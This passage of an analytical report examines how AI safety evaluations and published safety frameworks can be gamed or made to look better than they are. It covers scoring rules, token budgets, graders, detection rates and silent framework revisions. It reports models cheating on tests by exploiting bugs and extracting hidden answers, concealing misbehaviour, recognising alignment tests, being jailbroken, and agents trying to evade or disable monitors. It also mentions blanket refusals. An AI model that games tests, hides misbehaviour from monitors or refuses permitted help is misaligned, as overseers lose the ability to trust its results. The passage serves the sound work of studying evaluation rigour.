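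These results assume that the developer can't tamper with the statistics and responds perfectly to the announced plan. Nobody has shown that real developers do this, and Burnat and Davidson present privacy-protected audits of AI harms as a future possibility. But the incentive doesn't seem to depend much on why the auditor sees some things better than others. An outside auditor who used biological tests in place of chemical ones, as OpenAI does, would give developers a reason to concentrate their safeguards on biology.

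### How often firms behave this way

None of these models can show how many developers game their reporting. The cut-off of 0.41 follows from assuming that half of developers hold a result, and nobody knows the real figure. Burnat and Davidson chose the bias of 0.05 in their audit simulation because it falls in the range where small samples matter, and they chose the samples of 1,000 and 100 to produce that range. Their simulated auditees follow an assigned strategy without weighing gains against penalties or considering their reputation. "Never" in the table therefore means only that a certain policy can't catch a certain tactic, regardless of how many firms use it.

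The disclosure models seem too pessimistic about companies' willingness to report bad news. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that these models can't explain how often managers volunteer bad earnings forecasts. Managers may do so to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. AI developers sometimes volunteer bad news too, as OpenAI did when it announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. But the finding may apply less to AI developers, because shareholders eventually see a company's earnings, while outsiders may never see the results of an unpublished safety test.

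Published data may show a clear pattern without showing whether it was deliberate. Burnat and Davidson drew on a 2025 audit of the EU's database of content-moderation decisions by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, who found inconsistencies in how platforms reported their actions. The audit did not establish whether any of the inconsistencies were intentional. To estimate how often AI developers report selectively, researchers would need to compare the results developers published with those they withheld.

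## How much a safety result changes with the choice of test

A developer that picks the best of several estimates gains more when the estimates differ more. Burnat and Davidson assumed a spread of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can measure the spread for real AI models by keeping the model the same and changing the test.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR uses such tests to estimate a model's *50% time horizon*, the task length, measured by the time a person would take, at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a 10-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 10 hours, however long the model itself runs.

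METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

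The estimate depends on what METR does with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method is to count the cheating runs as failures, which makes sense because the model didn't do the task as set. But the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule could underestimate its ability. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although someone worried about hacking might argue that finding hidden code is a dangerous skill in itself. Discarding the runs avoids scoring them either way, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable.

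METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results, and the interval around the middle one extends to more than five years of full-time work. The lowest depends heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed all three figures.

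These differences change how dangerous the model appears. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. A horizon of over 270 hours would have looked like an enormous leap. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

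An earlier OpenAI model showed a smaller version of the same effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's horizon at roughly 13 hours. After human reviewers identified the successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

METR published all three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and the rule behind each, so this isn't a case of gaming. Experiments like this one measure how much a developer could change a result by choosing the method, but they can't show that any developer has done so. The possible change is large, and a developer could report only the 11.3 hours and truthfully say that METR's standard method produced it.

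### Effort, tools and computing power

The score also depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its task. The harness includes the prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying after a mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information as a session gets longer. A tester who left out compaction would have underestimated the model.

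The budget a test gives a model has a similar effect. OpenAI cites an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even those results were a lower bound on what the models could do. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported a safer-looking result.

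OpenAI calls it "a measurement failure" when testers avoidably fail to draw out a model's full ability. If a score is still rising with more effort, OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe it as performance under a particular harness and budget, rather than as the limit of the model's ability. But testers who use far more resources than any plausible attacker could may overstate how likely or severe an attack on the model's safeguards would be. The evaluator therefore has to decide which attacker to imitate, and a developer that prefers a low score has a reason to choose one with few resources.

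Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the configuration of the computers that run a test can shift scores on coding benchmarks by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. In response, the maintainers of one such benchmark, Terminal-Bench, ran its tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits on time, processing power and memory that did not affect the final results. The new version of the benchmark has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous one, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or cases in which the model exceeded its output limit.

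### The number of attempts

Scores vary even when nobody changes the set-up. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at software problems from the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark, using three models and two harnesses. Most papers report the share of tasks a model solved when each task was run once. In this data, that share varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was selected. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

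With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a developer that reported the most favourable of five runs would gain about 1.7 points on average. That could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores, but it is small compared with the effects of scoring rules and token budgets. A developer that wanted a flattering result would probably gain more by changing the set-up than by repeating the test.

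The number of attempts matters more when a dangerous ability is rare. Suppose a model tries a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest success rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

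A model that never succeeded in the test could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. After 100 failures in a row, that upper limit drops to about 3%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 failures in a row.

A success rate of 14% might be enough for an attacker, who can usually try again. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluators also consider the expected cost of each success. If an attempt cost $50, for example, a model that succeeded 14% of the time would cost about $360 per success. These figures are far less reassuring than a report that the model failed in all the developer's tests.

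The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 20 used the same badly worded prompt, or lacked the same essential tool, they would probably all fail for the same reason and provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

### Answer formats and graders

Many tests measure whether a model behaves safely rather than what it can do. Anthropic's recommendations in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) define a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. Anthropic also acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

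Some of the choices that can change a result look trivial. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's warning that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on the order of the answer options. One likely reason the question format matters is that a multiple-choice question shows the model a safe answer, which it only has to recognise, while an open-ended question requires it to come up with that answer itself.

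Developers increasingly use another AI model to grade open-ended answers. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists the weaknesses that Anthropic has noted in these graders. They may overlook harmful information, or favour longer answers or models from their own developer. A grader might rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful instructions.

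Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are harmful and the grader misses 40% of them. If the grader makes no other mistakes, the published rate will be 3%. A developer could get this two-point reduction without changing the model by trying several graders and keeping the most lenient.

Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, and some evidence suggests that the two can disagree often. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. The model it tested agreed with experienced human researchers in 60% of cases. This figure can't serve as an error rate for safety graders, however, because judging a research proposal is quite different from spotting a harmful answer.

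### Refusals and safeguards

A refusal can make a model look safer in two ways. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model that refuses a task gets no credit for it, so it appears less capable. In a test of behaviour, the refusal usually counts as a success.

Testers often switch the safeguards off to measure a model's ability. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and what METR calls a "railfree" version. If a developer tests with the safeguards on, OpenAI recommends that the report state whether refusals affected the results and how many samples they compromised. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a model was unable to plan an attack or knew how and refused.

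According to OpenAI, expert testers at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that got past its safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. The testers used OpenAI's own coding tool to build a harness that applied the pattern repeatedly. A test with only simpler prompts would have supported only the claim that the safeguards resist simple prompts.

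A developer can have a sound safety reason for skipping a test with the safeguards off, even if that test would have produced the most alarming score. A model without safeguards may start probing systems outside the test. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, and it added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need a connection.

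Refusal rates are also a poor measure of safe behaviour. Anthropic's example is a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but fail to support a user in crisis or direct them to human help. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers to define what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count both harm and excessive refusal as failures.

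Tests that use single questions can miss problems that emerge over a conversation. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question may look harmless by itself. Anthropic has one AI model play the user, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. A model that handled each message properly 98% of the time, independently of the others, would score 98% on single messages but only about 90% on five-message conversations. With real users who escalate step by step, later replies would probably fail more often.

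Safety tests may measure something other than safety. In 2024, *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues, compared many AI models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise closely with general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, score higher on such a benchmark, and present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety. In its 2026 recommendations, Anthropic addresses the same weakness using the term *construct validity*, which means that a test measures what it claims to measure. It asks developers to define what they want to measure before testing.

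### What a clean result is worth

The limit of 14% after 20 failed attempts assumed that the testers would have noticed a success. Suppose instead that they detect only a share *d* of the successes. The calculation then gives a limit for *p* × *d*, so

*p* ≤ 0.139 / *d*

If the test detects half of the successes, the model's true success rate could be as high as 28% even after 20 clean attempts. If it detects fewer than about one in seven, 20 clean attempts can't rule out even a 100% success rate. Readers can't calculate these limits from the number of clean attempts unless the developer also publishes an estimate of *d*.

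The same problem affects tests for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Suppose one in ten models of some type has a serious hidden tendency of this sort, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects 90% of the bad models, a clean result reduces the probability that a model is bad from 10% to about 1%. If it detects 30%, the probability only falls to about 7%.

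Nobody seems to know the real detection rate. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It noted that the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour, and inferred that there might be more. In its March review of another version, METR (2026) kept this objection but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. A conclusion based on a test with an unknown detection rate can still be right, particularly if other evidence supports it.

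The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar point about the Claude 4 system card in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, asking whether Anthropic would have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that it was, but said that very little of this doubt came from evidence in the card.

The detection rate may be low partly because, as Bengio and colleagues noted, models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also concedes its models may understand how it monitors them better than its researchers think.

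Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would answer badly on purpose to avoid restrictions. It led the model to understand that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 got everything right in two versions of the test and 99.6% in a third. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. A report that gave only the scores would have been accurate, but much more reassuring than one that included this finding.

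Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. This suggests the tests are useful for comparing models, even if they can't be used to predict how often a given model will misbehave.

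GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR finds this somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI noticed and reported the misbehaviour and would probably have noticed something worse. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to evade detection. This makes sense, but it means that the number of problems found cannot settle whether a model is safe. For that, the developer needs a separate estimate of how much misbehaviour its monitoring catches.

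A developer could estimate a detection rate by creating misbehaviour on purpose and counting how often its monitors detect it. Kumari describes an OpenAI publication from October 2026 in which the company tested its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. OpenAI also uses AI agents to provoke failures in its models and then checks whether its safeguards still detect them. The resulting detection rate applies only to the kinds of failure that the company or its agents produced. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says of testing in general that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings in which the testers obtained them.

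### Details that would expose a favourable choice

Readers can't spot these choices unless the safety report describes the test. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, is meant to get developers to include that description. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge whether a report gives enough detail to assess the tests' rigor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with STREAM. The reports came out before the standard existed, so they aren't evidence of whether developers would follow it.

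ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, likewise asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. OpenAI's playbook is more specific about what reports by outside evaluators should contain, including the claim under test, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for cheating or refusals. Anthropic wants developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Applied to the experiments above, this advice would require roughly the following:

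| Choice | How it could make a model look safer | What a reader would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of cheating | Count every cheating run as a failure | The number of such runs and the result under each rule |
| Elicitation | Use a basic harness or a small budget | The tools, the budget and whether the score was still rising |
| Attempts | Publish one favourable run, or "no successes" after a few attempts | The number of runs, their spread and the upper limit on the success rate |
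| Format and grader | Use an easier format or a lenient grader | Sample questions and the grader's agreement with human experts |
| Safeguards | Present refusals as a lack of ability | Whether safeguards were on and how often the model refused |
| Measure of safety | Count only refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests and results for whole conversations |
| Search for misbehaviour | Report that the test found nothing | The share of planted failures detected and signs that the model recognised the test |

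Few of these details would help anyone build a weapon. A developer might have to withhold sample questions about pathogens, but it could publish the number of runs, the token budget and the refusal count with little risk. Confidentiality is therefore a weak reason to withhold most of the table.

A developer can describe a test completely and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies run and interpret their evaluations poorly, and that they mislead readers about this. If reports stated which claim a test supports, as OpenAI requests, readers could at least notice more easily when the test doesn't support the developer's conclusion.

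Even OpenAI's detailed list covers only the evaluations that appear in the report. Developers who follow it would report the number of attempts and retries within each test, but not which tests they ran and left out. A developer that ran five tests could complete every item on the list for the two most flattering ones without mentioning the other three.

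## What comparisons of published frameworks and reports show

Outsiders don't need a developer's cooperation to compare the documents it publishes, although they can't see the tests it leaves out. They can compare one company's framework with another's, an old version with a new one, or a promise with the report that should fulfil it.

### Twelve frameworks on one scale

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had published one after pledging to do so at the Seoul summit. Six other companies that made the same pledge had not published one. The researchers did this work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They adapted standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups.

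Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for a framework that doesn't mention the matter, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than one that it "may consider" doing it. One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can dispute any score they think is wrong.

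Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. This score, which they call the peer ceiling, was 54%.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
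| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |

The median alone is weak evidence of negligence, because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and AI risk management is young. The ceiling is more informative, since it consists of promises that at least one AI company has already made. But 16 of the 65 highest scores came from companies outside the five that the researchers count as leaders in capability. A company that doesn't build the most capable models may find it easy to promise strict treatment of them. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

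All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a *risk tolerance*, the most risk a company is willing to accept. None stated a tolerance that an outsider could check, such as "less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people". OpenAI puts numbers on severe harm but doesn't say what probability of it would be unacceptable. Google DeepMind refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Without a stated limit, a developer can interpret almost any test result as acceptable.

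Some companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Google DeepMind compared its models with "widely available" ones. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI has reserved a similar option.

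Suppose company A releases a model that helps novices with one step of making a weapon. Company B's next model can do the same, so it no longer enables anything unique, and B releases it with weaker safeguards. A can then cite B's release to justify weakening its own. Neither company has broken its framework, but the total risk has grown. According to Stelling and colleagues, the industry's Frontier Model Forum argues for such relative thresholds because fixed ones could put a careful developer at a disadvantage against a careless one. That is a real problem, but a relative threshold also makes the safety report harder to check, because a reader has to know which competing models the developer used for comparison and how well it tested them.

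### Tracing a promise from one version to the next

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and some of their scores fell as a result. For example, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues noted that without a changelog, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or weakening them.

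Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of this change developers disclose. The study collects every public version it could find of the frameworks of the same twelve developers. That makes 43 framework files, including some that developers replaced without changing the version label, along with nine companion documents and the developers' own accounts of their revisions. Seven developers had at least two versions to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, in four steps:

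1. List every commitment in the older version, whether the developer says it "must" do something or only that it "may".
2. Find the passage in the newer version that deals with the same thing, ignoring changes of wording or position. Then look for commitments in the newer version that have no predecessor.
3. Decide whether each commitment stayed the same, became stronger, became weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or is new. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, consequence or what the developer must disclose. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened.
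4. Read only the developer's account of the revision, and ask whether it would tell a reader that this commitment changed in this direction.

If it would, the change is *announced*. If the developer names the commitment or its type without giving the direction or substance of the change, the change is *partially announced*. Otherwise it is *silent*.

Meta, for example, announced a major weakening of its framework. The old version ruled out releasing a model in the "high" risk category, but the new one allows release if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate. Meta listed this in its changelog as a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It announced this change only partially, writing in its changelog that it was "adjusting" the cadence without specifying whether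 reviews would become more or less frequent. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. It kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation and didn't mention the change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the developer's account doesn't identify. The strict version counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient version doesn't:

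strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share of unannounced changes is 67% (58 of 86) at the strict rate, which includes partially announced changes, and 31% (27 of 86) at the lenient rate, which excludes them.

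In its account of this revision, which ran to more than 14,000 words, Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral commitments to pause, the most consequential change. But it didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document.

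| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
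| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. Zhu gives no rate for xAI, so the totals exclude its 88 material changes. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

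The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. A developer may announce a change to a whole section in one sentence without identifying several of the commitments in it. Zhu also counted sections instead of commitments, treating a section's changes as announced if the developer had announced any of them. This lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Which way the promises moved

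Zhu found 306 material changes across the twelve pairs, not counting new commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Without the changes that went in both directions, the share is 70%.

The three-quarters figure excludes the 173 commitments the developers added, 57 of them in Meta's revision alone. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up only about 48% of all changes. Such percentages can't show whether a framework became weaker overall, because they count every commitment equally. Dropping a promise to pause training has the same weight as halving the frequency of a policy review.

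Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers were about as likely to leave out a weakening altogether as a strengthening, but more likely to mention a weakening without making clear what had changed.

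The strict difference would arise by chance about 2% of the time under a standard significance test (p = 0.022). That test assumes the changes are independent, but changes in the same revision share one changelog. Taken separately, seven of the eight revisions show the gap in the same direction, which would happen about 3.5% of the time if direction made no difference. Some of those seven gaps rest on very few cases. For example, OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings. The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but not strong.

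Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research is a good example of an unclear announcement. In version 2.0 of its framework, one threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress accelerating "from historical rates". This wording drops the 2x figure and the baseline years, and it excludes a model that could have this effect but has not yet been used for it. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu codes the change as partially announced, so it counts as silent only under the strict reading. Stelling and colleagues had already pointed out the loss of precision and lowered the company's score for it, and Zhu cites their comparison.

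A developer might unintentionally leave changes out of its changelog. The people who write it know what they set out to change, but may overlook other commitments that shifted along the way. Zhu thinks this could explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why they are vaguer about weakened commitments. To explain the vagueness, Zhu uses an older idea from sociology, that organisations tend to display the formal rules they add and stay quiet about the ones they loosen. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since the writers may have been enthusiastic about the new provisions.

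### A reason is not a list

California and the EU both regulate revisions to safety frameworks. As Zhu describes the rules, California's SB 53 gives a developer thirty days to publish a materially changed framework and a justification for the change. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess their framework at least every twelve months, include a changelog in each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

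Zhu argues that a developer can meet both duties, to justify a change to its framework and to describe it, without telling readers which commitments changed. A company could write that it had "made safeguard requirements less prescriptive to keep up with the science". This would meet both duties, but readers couldn't tell how many commitments had changed. Zhu proposes that developers should also have to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text.

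Readers can compare the two versions, as this study did, only if the old one survives. Fourteen of the files came from the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog that covers four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Developers also replaced nine files without giving them a new version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta deleted words from the scope of its framework, which then no longer covered models that only matched the frontier.

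Anthropic has published *redlines*, copies that mark every edit, for five of its revisions, but not for the large one from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu traced one of the five and found five material changes, all of which the redline marked. By the strict standard, Anthropic's two written summaries of the same revision did not disclose two of those changes. However, a redline gives a trivial correction and a lost commitment the same prominence. A list of material changes solves that problem but lets the developer decide which changes are material. Requiring both would probably work best, since readers could use the redline to check that the list was complete.

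Most of the evidence that a list would help comes from this one redline. Zhu also reports that developers who itemised more points tended to have lower silent rates (rank correlation −0.58), but with only eight revisions, this could easily be due to chance. The correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes, which seems a better measure of detail. Strict silence was 60% in the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are far too few to show what the law did.

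### How reliable the coding is

Zhu wrote the coding rules, was the only human coder, and settled the disputed cases. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the checks. Anthropic's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing indicates that this skewed the results, but coding by a human team with no stake in the hypothesis would be a better test. The study publishes the passages behind each decision, so such a team could repeat the work.

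Agreement was high on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much lower on whether the developer had announced it. On a sample of 50 commitments, checks by two other Claude models gave agreement scores of 0.59 and 0.60 on that question. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced.

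After re-examining the disputed cases, Zhu lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%. The strict rate therefore seems fairly solid, while the lenient rate depends heavily on how generously the coder reads a changelog. Nobody has applied the same measure to other regulated standards, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual, but it is high enough that an auditor shouldn't rely on a developer's summary to find out what has changed.

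### Grades for whole companies

Other scorecards cover much more than frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

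| Company | Overall | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
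| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. This finding is consistent with the document comparisons but isn't fully independent of them, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the safety frameworks domain and left only the grading to its panel.

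Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but it scored only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. An extra 0.12 in one of the six domains, less than half a step on the grading scale, would have been enough to keep the higher grade. The institute had also added a panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, since the previous edition, so OpenAI's grade could have fallen even if its practices had not changed.

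Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed the survey. Mistral, which finished last, criticised the index in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It argued that the index penalises companies whose customers can download the models and build in the safety controls they need. Customers can also leave those controls out, so Mistral's argument explains some missing safeguards but not the lack of a published framework. Axios cautioned that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A few indicators do reward cooperation with the institute or agreement on policy, such as whether a company completed the survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

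Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition appeared in 2025, measures whether companies disclose certain categories of information, rather than safety. A company that generally discloses its test results gets credit for that category, even if it later revises its testing policy without announcing the change. According to Zhu, the index found that developers' transparency improved at first and then declined.

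### Raising a score without changing practice

Google DeepMind scored only 12% on governance in SaferAI's assessment, partly because it had replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". If it copied the best governance provisions from the other eleven frameworks into its own and changed nothing else, its governance score would rise to 75%. Since governance is a quarter of the total, its overall score would rise from 20% to about 36%, moving it from fifth place to first. The new score would be too high if the company ignored the copied provisions, but if they described what it already did, the old score had been too low.

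Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also point out that their criteria give a company credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. A developer gets credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, and for promising an outside audit even if it picks an incompetent auditor. The Future of Life Institute looks at more kinds of evidence, including benchmark results and news reports, but it can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

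SB 53 may discourage precise commitments, because a large developer could violate the law by breaking one in its framework. A lawyer might well advise the company to write "may" instead of "will", which would lower the framework's score even if the company's engineers worked exactly as before.

Scores also go out of date. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, the highest of the twelve scores, for version 2.2 of its framework, which Anthropic has since changed in 86 material ways. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they scored and rescore after each revision.

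### Changed promises, missing results and unreported tests

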